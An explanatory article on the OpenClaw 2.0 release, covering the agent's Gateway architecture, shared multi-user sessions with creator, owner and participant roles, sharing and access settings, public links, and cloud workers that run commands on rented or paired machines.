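# OpenClaw 2.0: shared cloud sessions and the move from personal assistant to company tool

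## What was OpenClaw, and what did version 2.0 change?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as a shell, a browser or a mail account. People install it on their own computers and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as a personal assistant, and a non-profit foundation now looks after it. Version 2.0 (numbered v2026.8.1) came out on 30 August 2026. It let several people work with one agent in the same conversation, so a family, a team or perhaps a company could try to use it together. It also let the agent's work run on machines other than the one that hosts OpenClaw.

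### From a chat message to a finished task

OpenClaw's post announcing the release includes an example. Your brother messages you to ask which iPad you bought for your dad. You tell the agent that he has just written and ask it to find the answer and send it to him, instead of searching your email for the receipt yourself.

If you type that into Telegram, the message goes first to the Gateway, a server program that runs all the time and holds conversations, credentials and settings. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a documentation page from before 2.0, a single Gateway on each host maintains every connection to a messaging service. The browser app, the command line and the Mac app connect to it as clients, by default only from the same machine.

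The Gateway then identifies the session the message belongs to. A session is one continuing conversation with an agent, together with its files and history. The transcript is the stored record of the session's messages and tool use. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent's information about a task has to come from the transcript, files or saved notes every time.

To begin the agent's turn, the software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the transcript, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model may run at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or on the user's own hardware. It outputs a request to search the mailbox for a receipt. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. The model now has the receipt in its input and requests a second tool, which sends an iMessage to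 the brother. A third call produces a short confirmation and no further tool requests, and the turn ends. According to the unofficial guide OpenClaw Lab, the confirmation goes back to wherever the request came from, which in this case is Telegram. Agentway, another unofficial guide, adds that OpenClaw then updates the session and compacts the history if it has grown too long.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness". The smallest harness in the study fits its loop, its one tool and its limits into roughly 100 lines of code. Most of the eleven are built to write software. The paper included OpenClaw as a contrast and classed it as a "multi-channel gateway". OpenClaw differed from the others in having an always-running server in front of the loop, which a person could reach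 from any chat app.

### From playground project to foundation

Steinberger first published the software as Warelay, then renamed it CLAWDIS and later Clawdbot. It became Moltbot in late January 2026, after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a trademark complaint, and OpenClaw three days later. The project grew quickly despite the name changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “peter-steinberger”*, dated the first commit to 25 November 2025 and counted 10,000 commits from 600 contributors less than three months later.

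In February 2026 Steinberger announced on his personal site, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised OpenAI would continue to support the project as open source.

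The foundation followed in July, with the software company Red Hat among its founding members. It is an American non-profit whose stated purpose is to keep the code independent and under the permissive MIT licence. It hired the project's first full-time staff, and OpenClaw's announcement lists ten people. The announcement also says that Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads a team at OpenAI, which is a major donor to the foundation. The foundation wants OpenClaw to be neutral ground for every model and every lab, which is a little awkward when its lead developer works for one of those labs. The licence is a firmer guarantee of independence, since anyone may copy the code and continue developing it without him.

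### Built for one person

The foundation's announcement describes personal AI as something that "answers to you and you alone". Before 2.0 this was close to a technical description.

Each OpenClaw agent had one main session, and by default every direct message went into it, whichever app it came from. This let one person continue the same conversation when switching from phone to laptop. But if two people messaged the same agent, their conversations shared a context, and what the first told the agent could surface in a reply to the second. OpenClaw had a setting that separated direct messages by sender, and the newsletter theagentstack, in *OpenClaw Architecture*, advised anyone running an agent for more than just themselves to turn it on.

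According to an early copy of the project's introduction to the code, which OpenClaw users still keep online, an unknown sender received a short pairing code and the agent did not process the message. The owner could then approve the code, which added the sender to a list. Pairing controlled who could talk to the agent, but an approved sender was talking to an agent that had access to the owner's accounts and files.

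Security notices rested on the same assumption. An advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in versions up to February 2026 that could leak one user's transcripts into another's session. The advisory rates the practical risk as generally low because most people ran a single agent or worked in trusted surroundings. On a shared agent with less trusted users, the flaw could expose transcript content.

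### An accidental version 2.0

The team had not planned a version 2.0. It set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, then found that doing this properly meant also cleaning up messaging, memory, plugins, automations and most of the rest of the software. That is why Hannes Rudolph, the project's community manager, titled his announcement "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally". The team was also growing, and the code's foundations and the release process could no longer handle the volume of work, so the developers reworked both together.

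OpenClaw put out 106 releases in the 230 days from its first commit to mid-July, about one every two days. It then released nothing for nearly seven weeks. The next release included over 16,000 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a maintainer has accepted), roughly half of all those OpenClaw had ever merged. They came from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project.

These figures show the effort behind the release better than they show what users would notice. The maintainers' pages of OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list 17,675 pull requests and direct commits, and assign 6,364 of them, more than a third, to tests, release machinery and other internal matters. Many of the rest are tiny, such as one that slows a spinning icon. The release was still far larger than a normal one. The notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1*, a later version, list 1,186 pull requests from 281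 contributors.

Version 2.0 also came after some of the excitement about OpenClaw had faded. TechSpot observed that rivals had adopted its approach in products such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork, and that OpenClaw's remaining users had complained through July about Gateways that failed to start after an update. The team says it spent seven weeks testing upgrades, which was a sensible response to those complaints.

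### The browser app and the setup

OpenClaw overhauled its browser app, the Control UI, in March 2026. OpenClaw Report, an unofficial site, described the new version as a dashboard with separate views for an overview, chat, configuration, agents and sessions. Version 2.0 removes the overview and opens directly into a conversation, with the other sessions listed in a sidebar.

A new session now starts with a setup screen. According to the notes on the new interface in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the user can choose the agent, the model, how much reasoning the model should do, the opening message, the folder to work in and the computer that will do the work. Once the agent is running, each tool call appears beside its result. If an action needs permission, the request appears in the conversation that triggered it, and closing the list of requests leaves them pending. The user can also type "/btw"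 to ask a question in a side conversation without cluttering the main history.

Files, code changes, a terminal and a small browser can sit in panels next to the chat. The file editor cannot create or delete files, the panel that shows code changes is read-only, and the browser panel works only for administrators. OpenClaw added a docked "Home" conversation and a Linux desktop companion in v2026.8.2, not in 2.0.

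The app also starts faster. In the developers' test, startup time fell from about 1.6 seconds to 575 milliseconds because the browser has less to load, with 45 script requests, down from 140. The test used a simulated Gateway with an artificial delay, so startup times on a real installation may differ. Recent conversations also appear sooner, partly because the app keeps a limited, unencrypted copy of the transcript in the user's browser profile, which is a privacy risk on a shared computer.

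OpenClaw also simplified setup, which used to require a good deal of configuration before the first conversation. The guided setup introduced in v2026.8.1 first looks for AI access the user may already have: a sign-in to ChatGPT, Codex or Claude, an API key (a password that lets a program use a paid model), or a model running locally. It checks that the chosen model can answer before saving the choice. Most of the remaining configuration can wait, and the user can do much of it by talking to the agent.

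### Sessions move into a database

Version 2.0 also made a less visible change to how OpenClaw stores conversations. Previously, each session's transcript was a text file with one record per line, and a separate index file matched sessions to transcripts. The new version stores each agent's sessions and transcripts in their own SQLite database. SQLite is a database engine that runs inside the program and keeps its data in an ordinary file. Other records, including device sign-ins, also moved to SQLite. In the storage notes of OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the team presents the change mainly as an improvement to backups, because users can now create, verify and restore snapshots with the same set of tools.

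Going back to an older, file-based version after upgrading is hard. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, users must first restore the archived transcript files with the new version's command-line tool. Even then, the older version will not show any session created after the move. Because of these limits, users are advised to make a verified backup before upgrading.

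This concern proved real for some users. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* reports reactions ranging from smooth upgrades to failed migrations, broken Gateways and lost automations. It gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were.

### The colleague who could not join

Shared sessions were not part of the original plan either, but came out of the way the team was working. Steinberger, quoted by InfoQ, says that about two months before the release the developers set out to build OpenClaw with OpenClaw, and gradually moved everyone from coding harnesses on their own machines to one shared agent. As they handed more work to their agents, they wanted to work on tasks together and sometimes hand a whole task to someone else.

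At the time, bringing in a colleague meant giving up what the agent had learned about the task so far, Rudolph writes in the OpenClaw announcement. When a developer spends an afternoon with an agent on a bug, the session's transcript holds the files the agent has read, the fixes that failed and the instructions it received. A colleague who opens a new session starts with an empty transcript, so the developer has to explain everything again to both the colleague and the colleague's agent. Group chats did not solve this, because although an agent could already take part in one, OpenClaw gave each group its own session, separate from the work under way elsewhere.

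Version 2.0 opens the existing session to other people. A colleague can join work in progress or take it over, and the agent continues from the same transcript.

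## How do several people work with one agent in a shared session?

Several people can share an OpenClaw agent by opening the same session in the Control UI, where the agent replies to all of them. This is meant for people who trust each other, since anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it is able to do. The software records who started a session, who is responsible for it now and who has contributed. The person who started it can decide how much the others may do.

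Suppose a web shop has been charging some customers twice for postage. Ana starts a session and asks the agent to find the bug. Ben suggests a change to the fix, and Ana then hands the session to Chen, who finishes the job.

Ana, Ben and Chen each need a personal sign-in on the company's Gateway. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.9.2*, people who connect with the same token or password share one identity. If the three of them did that, the Gateway could not distinguish between them, and most of what follows would not work.

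### Creator, owner and participants

OpenClaw attaches three kinds of names to a session.

A session's creator is whoever started it. The Gateway records the creator's name once, if it can determine who that was, and never changes it. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Multi-user mode* (version of 5 December 2026), the creator and Gateway administrators control who may see the session, and the creator keeps this control even after someone else becomes responsible for the session.

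The owner is the person or agent currently responsible for the session. OpenClaw compares the role to the assignee of an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The creator is the first owner, but the role can move at any time, and the Gateway records who moved it and when.

A session's participants are everyone whose input it has accepted, including people who write through a chat app and other agents that make requests. People who only watch are not participants, and the session's own agent never appears on the participant list. The Gateway normally stops adding names to the list at 32, but people already on it can keep contributing.

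When Ana sends her first message, she is the session's creator, owner and only participant. The agent works with her access, so any limits an administrator has placed on her apply to the turn.

Ana automatically got a creator's rights because she started the session in the browser. If she had started it from Slack, the creator would be a Slack sender, and OpenClaw does not treat a matching ID as proof that this sender is the Ana who signs in to the Gateway. She would not automatically get those rights, and an administrator would have to manage the sharing for her.

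Most of this arrived with version 2.0. A copy of OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* from 22 July 2026 describes only a creator, avatars for people who are watching and a filter for finding one person's sessions. The creator's name could then come from the label on a paired device. A copy from the next day describes the write-once record, which used the person's profile on the Gateway. Neither copy mentions a separate owner or a list of participants. Both date from after the previous release, OpenClaw's *v2026.7.1* (2026), on 13 July, so they describe software still in development. The change list for v2026.8.1 includes the creator record and, as a later addition, ownership and participant tracking, so all three reached users in 2.0.

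### Four sharing settings

A session has one of four settings that control what other signed-in people can do.

| Setting | What a colleague can do |
|---|---|
| Shared | Read the session and send messages to the agent |
| Read-only | Read the session |
| Suggest | Read the session and propose messages for someone else to accept |
| Draft | Nothing yet: the session stays out of colleagues' sidebars until someone publishes it |

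These are upper limits, since an administrator can restrict a person further. The creator can also add people to a session as members, each with their own level of access.

All four settings date from 2.0. OpenClaw's release notes describe them as letting someone else read, suggest changes, "work in a draft" or participate directly. That wording is a little misleading, because a draft is a session hidden from colleagues, not a private space for them to write in. The notes also list "owners or administrators" as the people who choose the setting, while the December documentation lists the creator and administrators. Either the rule changed or the notes used "owner" loosely.

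Ana starts her session as a draft because she does not yet know whether the bug is real. Administrators can still see it, with a faded ghost icon beside its name. If the agent opens helper sessions to run tests, they start as drafts too. Publishing the main session does not publish the helper sessions, so Ben could later read the conversation but not find the tests it refers to.

A draft saves its transcript as usual. OpenClaw 2.0 also has a separate incognito mode, off by default, that leaves no transcript on disk. Incognito messages disappear when the Gateway restarts, but the model provider still receives them and whoever runs the Gateway can watch them live.

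After an hour, the agent has found the cause of the double charge, and Ana changes the session from Draft to Suggest. She is still the session's creator, owner and only participant.

### Ben suggests a change

The agent plans to remove the second postage charge from the checkout page. Ben reads this and remembers that the shop's invoices use the same calculation. He suggests correcting the calculation instead, which would also fix the invoices. The agent doesn't act on his suggestion until Ana accepts it.

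Once she does, the suggestion becomes Ana's message. It runs with her access, appears under her name and picture, and reaches the agent as something Ana wrote. A small "Suggested by" label under the message credits Ben.

Accepted text runs with Ana's access so that the decision and the authority stay with the same person, much as when a maintainer merges an outsider's code into a project. The Suggest setting exists to keep Ben from directing the agent himself. If the text ran with Ben's access, he would get a turn of his own, and the agent might fail halfway through because it needed a folder that Ana can use but he can't.

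The rule also makes it risky to accept suggestions carelessly. If Ana may change the live shop and Ben may not, a suggestion from Ben that ends with "and then put it live" will run with Ana's permission once she accepts it. She should read it as carefully as she would read her own message before sending it.

An early September copy of OpenClaw's chat documentation describes a rewind button that returns a session to the point before a chosen message. The button requires administrator access and does not undo changes the agent has made to files.

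Ana is still the creator and owner at this stage. Ben is probably not a participant, because OpenClaw counts the accepted suggestion as Ana's turn and credits Ben only through the label. OpenClaw can add "Co-authored-by" lines, which name additional authors, to code changes from a session, and it uses the participant records to decide whom to name. Ben may therefore need to send a message of his own to be listed as a co-author.

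Suggestions shipped in 2.0, and according to the release notes, each one stays attributed to the person who made it. The rule about whose access applies comes from the December documentation, so it may have been different at first.

### Seeing who else is there

The Control UI uses different avatar styles to show who is responsible for a session and who is present. A solid avatar marks the session's owner and dims when the owner is not connected. Ringed or translucent avatars show who is connected or watching now and disappear when those people leave. If others have contributed, a second avatar or a number appears behind the owner's. Someone who uses OpenClaw alone doesn't see the ownership display.

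When someone types in the Control UI, others watching the session can also see the text as it is typed, in a pale bubble marked "Typing · not sent". The preview follows the writer's cursor and fades soon after they pause. OpenClaw does not store the preview or send it to the model. Seeing it can save time when two people are about to give the agent the same instruction, but some people will dislike having colleagues read a sentence before they have decided to send it.

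Each person also has a card that shows details such as their time zone, how long they have been connected and when they were last active. Opening another session, typing and sending a message all count as activity, but a reply from the agent does not. Anyone with read access to the Gateway can see this timing information, even for people who are not watching a session. The card also lists the person's sessions, except those the viewer is not allowed to open.

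Presence was already in the July documentation. Typing previews and activity cards are in the change list for 2.0.

### Ana hands the session to Chen

Ana has to leave, so she opens the session's menu, selects "Assign to…" and picks Chen. Chen's avatar replaces hers on the session. The transcript stays in place, so Chen can continue from there. Since v2026.9.2, the menu has listed every registered colleague, including those who are offline, which is useful for handoffs across time zones.

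Becoming the owner does not give Chen any new access, however. The session is still set to Suggest, so Chen is responsible for the work but can only make suggestions about it. Ana also has to switch the session to Shared, which she can do because she is still the creator. Chen would need an administrator's rights to do it.

Only the creator and administrators can archive a session or restore it, too. Assigned owners used to be able to do both, but OpenClaw had removed that permission by December. An owner can still stop running work if they have access to the session. Ownership mainly shows who is assigned to the task and gives little control over it. If Ana left the company, an administrator would have to make any later changes to the sharing.

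The handoff does change whose personal instructions the agent follows. People can save instructions, such as a preference for short answers, and the session follows those of its current owner. After the handoff, it follows Chen's, even when Ana sends the message. The session keeps the model account it started with, so Chen's requests may still go through Ana's account.

Just after the handoff, Ana is the creator and still the only participant, and Chen is the owner. Then Chen asks the agent to run all the tests and prepare the change for review. That message makes Chen a participant, and the turn runs with Chen's access. If Ana writes again the next day, that turn will run with her access.

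Agents can also own sessions and reassign them. Suppose Chen asks the agent to open a separate, visible session to check old invoices. The agent is normally the new session's creator, but Chen becomes its owner because Chen made the request and owns the original session. If Ana had made the same request, the agent would own the new session. When the agent confirms the new session in a chat app, it posts a link and the owner's name so people can see who is supposed to look after it.

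### Mentions and invitations

To ask Ben to check the invoices, Chen types "@" and chooses Ben from a list. Typing his name without choosing it sends ordinary text and alerts nobody. One message can mention up to ten people. OpenClaw added mentions in v2026.9.2, so they were not part of 2.0.

Ben finds the mention in his notifications, where it stays for up to seven days. Restarting the Gateway originally deleted all these entries, but since OpenClaw *v2026.9.3* they survive restarts and upgrades.

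According to the December documentation, whether the agent responds to a message depends on where it mentions a colleague. If Chen starts a message by mentioning Ben and asks whether the fix covers refunds, the message is for Ben, so the agent does not reply or change what it is doing. It will have the message as context on its next turn. If Chen asks the agent to rerun the tests and mentions Ben at the end, the agent runs the tests and Ben gets a notification. Chen can address both by starting with Ben and then calling the agent by name. This lets colleagues talk to each other in a session without the agent answering every time.

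A mention can also give someone access to a session. In v2026.9.2, mentioning a person who could not read a conversation did not let them in, but by December a mention from the session's creator or an administrator could make that person a member. This applies to people whose Gateway role requires an invitation to enter other people's sessions or to do more in them. They become members when the message is sent. Names in plain text or in the agent's own output do not invite anyone.

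Other participants cannot invite people this way. Chen owns the session but did not create it, so if Ben needed an invitation, Chen would have to ask Ana.

The list can include people who have never used the Gateway. Where OpenClaw ID accounts are in use, an administrator can create an invitation link for an email address and mention that person immediately. The Gateway stores the mention and the access under a placeholder that nobody can sign in as. The newcomer can see the mention once an administrator approves their request to join.

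Ben becomes a participant when he replies in the session, saying that the change also needs a test for refunds, not when he is mentioned. Ana is still the creator and Chen is still the owner, and the participants are now Ana, Chen and Ben. If Ben asks the agent to write that test, the agent uses Ben's access.

### What the agent sees of who wrote what

When the agent is idle, a person's message starts a turn and the agent's reply appears below it. If at least two identified people have written in the session, a small "Replying to" marker on the reply names the person whose message started the turn.

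It is harder to tell who directed the agent's work when someone writes while it is working. Depending on the settings, the message either waits in a queue or steers the turn, meaning the Gateway inserts it into the work under way. Suppose Chen has asked the agent to prepare the change for review, and halfway through Ana adds that it should leave the checkout page's layout alone. With steering, the model has instructions from both of them in one turn and produces one result. The marker names Chen, although Ana decided part of what the agent did.

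The Gateway can also combine several queued messages into one transcript entry. A team that wants a clearer record can have follow-ups wait until the agent has finished, but corrections then reach the agent later, and some messages may still be combined.

This is why OpenClaw calls the attribution of turns "best-effort", as it already did in July. The list of participants records who gave the session input, but not which words were theirs. The Gateway writes the list in the background so that it never delays a turn.

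The ambiguity also affects work the agent delegates. If it opens a helper session during a turn that several people have steered, the helper acts by default for the person the Gateway treats as the turn's requester. The agent can name another signed-in participant instead, as long as that person's authority is still valid.

The agent never receives typing previews. If Ben adds a thumbs-up to one of its replies, the agent gets a short system notice on its next turn, but the reaction does not start a turn. Removing the thumbs-up produces a second notice.

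OpenClaw has also had bugs that misidentified people. OpenClaw says v2026.8.1 fixed an activity page that credited the wrong participants and stopped messages from chat apps from being wrongly attributed to someone with a Gateway profile. The software is now more cautious, so an older message without firm evidence of its sender keeps its saved name but shows initials instead of a profile picture, even if that person did write it.

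This is good enough for everyday work, since Chen can usually tell from the conversation what Ana wanted. But if a file disappears and the company wants to know who told the agent to delete it, the transcript is a good place to start, though the name on the turn doesn't prove who gave the instruction.

### When someone loses access during a task

Suppose Ana invited Ben as a member who could send messages, then lowers his access to read-only while the agent is writing his refund test. According to the December documentation, the Gateway stops the work Ben started in that session, unless his device still has permission to send there. The partial reply remains, but any commands and helper agents it started also stop. Everyone in the session sees a notice that a run stopped because Ben's access changed. Ben cannot bypass the change by retrying an old message, but Ana can invite him back with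 a new mention.

Turning the session back into a draft does not interrupt a reply Ben has already started. If an administrator gives Ben a lower role on the Gateway, his work stops in every session. But if the administrator edits the permissions of his role instead, the change applies only from his next message. In an emergency, removing someone or lowering their role is therefore safer than editing the role's permissions.

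Ben can also keep reading for a moment after Ana removes him, because his browser may finish receiving any part of the history that was already being sent. The 2.0 release notes include a related warning, which Help Net Security repeated, that access someone has lost can briefly look available until the page refreshes or the Gateway rejects their action.

Ben remains on the list of participants, because the list is a history of who has contributed and gives nobody access.

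### Public links

The settings so far concern people who can sign in. Since v2026.9.3, a session's creator or a Gateway administrator can also create a public link that lets anyone who has it read the session. None of the four sharing settings makes a session public by itself. Ana might use a public link to show the finished investigation to the company that makes the shop's payment software. Chen could not create one, because owning a session does not include that right.

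The first version of public access created a special link that showed only the text of the conversation, without images, files or the agent's tool use. By December OpenClaw had dropped these links, and anyone can now open a public session at its normal address. Visitors can also see shared images, saved interactive widgets and summaries of the agent's tool use. They still cannot see full tool results, the model's reasoning or hidden messages, and they cannot download files.

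Public access covers future messages as well as existing ones. If Ana publishes the session and Chen pastes a customer's address into it a week later, anyone with the link can read the address. Ana can switch public access off, but she can't delete copies people have already saved. If she switches it on again, the same link works for everyone who kept it.

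## What makes a session a cloud session, and where does the work run?

A cloud session is one whose commands and file edits run on a machine other than the Gateway's host. It can have just one user. Ana, Ben and Chen could have fixed the postage bug in a shared session that wasn't a cloud session, with every test running on the machine that hosts the shop's Gateway.

The phrase "shared cloud session" joins these two properties, but users set them separately. The sharing setting controls who can take part, while the session's placement (the machine assigned to it) controls where commands run. If Ana runs a draft on a rented machine, it is a cloud session that her colleagues can't see. When OpenClaw announced version 2.0, it used the phrase to describe bringing colleagues into live work or handing it over, and didn't mention where the commands run.

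OpenClaw doesn't host a cloud service, despite the word "cloud". Its documentation page *Cloud Sessions* defines the term as "an ordinary session whose coding work runs on another machine". The user's own Gateway either rents that machine from a cloud company or connects to one the user already has, so an old Mac under a desk can host a cloud session. Whoever runs the Gateway arranges and pays for the machines. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a cloud session by contrast runs by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, with no separate charge for the machine.

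### Three places to run a session

Users choose a place when they start a session, and the chat looks the same whichever they choose.

| Place | What the machine is | What it suits | If the machine disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway host | The computer that runs OpenClaw | Everyday sessions | Nothing works until it returns |
| Paired device | A computer the user already owns | Spare Macs, build machines, servers | The session waits for it |
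| Cloud worker | A temporary rented machine | Extra capacity, long jobs, keeping work off the user's own machines | A later message can start a replacement |

Work runs on the Gateway host by default. To add a paired device, the user pastes a command into a terminal on that computer and agrees to let it host sessions. The device then connects to the Gateway and reports how many sessions it can run at once, which by default is one per processor core. The device's owner can choose to run each session in a container, which separates the session from the rest of the computer.

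OpenClaw gets its cloud workers through Crabbox, a separate command-line program that rents machines from Amazon Web Services, Hetzner and other providers. An administrator sets up a profile that specifies the provider, the type of machine and how long it may run. In September, the cloud option was hidden until a profile existed. By December, users could choose it without one, and OpenClaw could suggest a profile for an administrator to save. Starting a session on a cloud worker requires an administrator's permission, but starting one on a paired device requires only ordinary write access.

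All three places were available in version 2.0, as the technology site tbreak reported. According to OpenClaw's 2.0 release notes, the software that the Gateway sends to paired devices leaves out a component for interactive terminals, so programs that require someone to type into them may not work on those devices.

Someone who doesn't mind which paired device does the work can choose "Auto (least-busy device)". The Gateway then picks the device with the least work relative to its capacity. OpenClaw can also use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in place of its own runtime. Codex sessions don't count towards a device's capacity, so the Gateway ranks the eligible devices by ID instead, and the one it picks may not be the least busy.

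### From dispatch to a working machine

Suppose the web shop wants to test the corrected postage calculation on every combination of product and destination. The job will take about three hours and would slow down everyone else on the Gateway if it ran there. Eva, who administers the Gateway, opens the new-session screen, selects the shop's GitHub repository and a cloud profile, and types her request.

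Before the agent gets the request, the Gateway has to dispatch the session, which means finding a machine and getting it ready. The first dispatch can take several minutes, according to a September copy of OpenClaw's documentation.

The Gateway first asks Crabbox for a machine, using an ID it has already saved. If the Gateway crashes just after sending the request, it can repeat the request with the same ID and get the same machine, so the shop doesn't pay for two.

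The new machine then downloads the repository. The Gateway records which commit (saved version of the code) the session started from, so a colleague's later changes on GitHub don't alter the starting point. The machine installs the packages the project needs, following the repository's setup instructions if it has any, and then installs the OpenClaw software.

At this point the provider can take a snapshot of the machine's disk, which OpenClaw calls a warm image. Later sessions on the same project can start from it and skip much of the preparation. The machine joins the Gateway only after the snapshot has started, and every later machine has to join with its own credentials.

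The worker joins by connecting to the Gateway's public address. Many personal installations will fail here, because by default a Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer. OpenClaw checks for this before renting anything and stops if the worker couldn't reach the Gateway. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home therefore has to make the Gateway reachable from the internet before using a cloud worker.

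Once the worker is ready, the Gateway sends Eva's request to the agent. If she cancels during preparation, her message stays on the screen, marked as unsent, and she can retry it. The notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2* list the ability to interrupt preparation as a fix, so canceling may not have worked properly in 2.0.

Eva's session began from a GitHub address, but a session can also begin from a folder on the Gateway if that folder is a Git repository. The Gateway then makes a separate working copy for the session and sends its files to the worker, including unpublished changes. It doesn't continuously sync its copy with the worker's. If someone later adds a file to the Gateway's copy, the agent won't see it until the user stops the worker and dispatches the session again.

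The 2.0 notes already describe starting a cloud worker in a selected repository, but OpenClaw's later v2026.9.3 notes present "repository-backed work in the cloud" as a highlight. The difference is probably that the Gateway no longer needs its own copy of the project.

### Where the agent's loop runs

In a cloud session, part of the agent's loop of model calls and tool use runs on the Gateway and part on the remote machine. Which part runs where depends on whether the session uses OpenClaw's own runtime or Codex.

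With OpenClaw's own runtime, the loop runs on the remote machine. To call the model, the worker sends the Gateway a request that names the model but contains no key. The Gateway adds the key, forwards the request to the model's provider and returns the answer. The worker then runs the next command itself and reports the result, which the Gateway saves in the transcript.

With Codex, the loop stays on the Gateway, along with the user's ChatGPT sign-in or API key. The Gateway sends only individual operations, such as running a test or changing a file, to the remote machine. If that machine is unavailable, the operation fails rather than running on the Gateway. This is sensible because the user may have chosen a remote machine to keep the agent's commands off the Gateway.

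A cloud worker takes the heavy work off the Gateway's computer, but in both cases the Gateway has to stay online because every call to the model goes through it. If Eva's Gateway ran on her laptop and she closed the lid, a command already running on the worker might finish, but the agent couldn't decide what to do next.

According to OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers*, the agent's tools for web search, memory and sending messages also run on the Gateway, even when the rest of the loop runs on a worker. A command that downloads a file runs on the worker.

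Running the loop remotely also limits how people can steer the agent in a shared session. On the Gateway, Ana could add an instruction while the agent was working on Chen's request. A worker running OpenClaw's own loop can't receive new instructions during a turn, so hers would wait in the queue until the agent had finished.

### Which credentials reach the worker

The keys and sign-ins for AI models never leave the Gateway, so someone who breaks into a worker won't find a key to copy and use to run up a bill. The Gateway can also hand work to a new machine without first giving that machine a model account.

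Model credentials stay on the Gateway, but a worker can still have access to GitHub. In a session that uses OpenClaw's own runtime, the Gateway makes its shared GitHub identity available to the commands the agent runs on the worker, so the agent can save its changes and push them to GitHub directly. In a Codex session, the agent has to ask the Gateway to publish the changes.

OpenClaw also rejects AWS machines that have a role attached. Such a role would let programs on the machine, including the agent's commands, use parts of the company's AWS account without a password.

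The worker may need a password to download private packages. By December, administrators could store such passwords on the Gateway as setup secrets. Commands on the worker receive only a placeholder, which a protected connection replaces with the real password when the request goes to an approved address.

Programs that call an AI model themselves need their access set up separately. If the shop's software includes a chatbot and Eva wants to test it on the worker, the chatbot can't use the key that the agent uses through the Gateway.

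### Bringing changed files back

At the end of each turn, the Gateway collects the files the agent changed, a step OpenClaw calls reconciliation. A follow-up message sent during this step waits until it finishes.

Eva's session started directly from GitHub, so the Gateway doesn't have a working copy to update. Instead, it stores the changed files as a checkpoint that later turns can't alter. A replacement machine can download the original commit and apply the checkpoint.

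A session that started from a folder on the Gateway is more complicated, because people may change the Gateway's copy while the agent changes the remote one. Suppose Chen runs such a session on a spare Mac in the office. The agent edits the postage file on the Mac while Ana edits the session's copy of it on the Gateway.

The Gateway compares both copies with the last version they had in common:

- If only the agent changed a file, the Gateway accepts the change.
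- If only someone on the Gateway changed it, their version stays.
- If both changed it, the Gateway keeps its own version and saves the agent's separately.

So Ana's edit stays in place. The turn still finishes, and a notice in the session lists the conflicting file and commands for viewing the agent's version or using it instead. The Control UI has shown these conflicts and how to resolve them since 2.0.

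This rule stops the agent from overwriting people's work, but it can leave the project inconsistent. If the agent also changed the invoice file to match its new postage calculation, the Gateway will accept that change because nobody else changed the file. The Gateway's copy then has Ana's postage calculation and an invoice file written for the agent's version. Chen should rerun the tests after any conflict, even if the agent said they passed, because the agent ran them on a different combination of files.

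Reconciliation preserves file contents but not the agent's commit history from the worker. If that history matters, the agent should push it to GitHub. OpenClaw also limits the transfer to 25,000 files and 256 MiB in total, so cloud sessions suit code changes better than jobs that produce a lot of data.

The Gateway uses the same process when someone moves a session to another machine. It interrupts any turn in progress, collects the changed files, shuts down the old worker and starts work on the new machine. It doesn't repeat the interrupted turn, so the user has to send the request again. Moving to a larger cloud worker follows the same steps, because OpenClaw replaces the machine instead of resizing it.

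### What happens when a session goes idle

Eva gets her results at one o'clock and goes to lunch. After 45 minutes without activity, the Gateway checks that no turn is running, no message is waiting and no changed files are left to collect. It then reconciles the files one last time and releases the machine. OpenClaw calls this suspension, but the provider actually deletes the machine.

When Eva asks a follow-up question at three, the Gateway rents another machine, using the warm image if there is one. It restores the files it had accepted, and the agent continues from the saved transcript. Programs that were running on the old machine are gone. Anything the agent installed outside the project folder during the session is usually gone too, because the snapshot was taken before the agent started work.

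The 45 minutes come from a profile that OpenClaw can suggest when an administrator hasn't created one. It uses a small Linux machine, turns warm images on and sets three time limits:

| Setting | Suggested value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Total lifetime | 4 hours | Ends the rental even if the agent is working |
| Idle timeout | 45 minutes | Lets Crabbox end the rental if the machine seems abandoned |
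| Suspend | 45 minutes | Makes the Gateway save the files and release an idle machine |

The idle timeout and the suspend setting cover different failures. While a session has a worker, the Gateway regularly signals that the machine is still in use, which prevents the idle timeout from expiring. If the Gateway loses power, the signals stop and the rental should end after about 45 minutes. Without the idle timeout, the machine could keep running until it reached its total lifetime limit.

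The four-hour limit starts when the machine is created, so it includes preparation time. Activity doesn't extend it. Eva's three-hour job fits, but a five-hour job would need a longer limit, and the company's Crabbox policy may allow up to 24 hours. A replacement machine has its own four-hour limit.

The suggested profile wasn't part of 2.0. A September copy of OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers* tells administrators to write their own and gives an example with an eight-hour lifetime. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, from early September, gives an example with a 24-hour lifetime. Automatic suspension and warm images shipped in 2.0, but suspension works only if the profile includes it. Without it, an idle worker keeps running until someone stops it or its lifetime ends.

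While a session is suspended, the shop pays only to store the snapshot. Charges for the machine can continue just after it stops, though, because the provider may accept the deletion request before carrying it out. The Control UI shows the machine as "destroying" until the provider confirms that it is gone.

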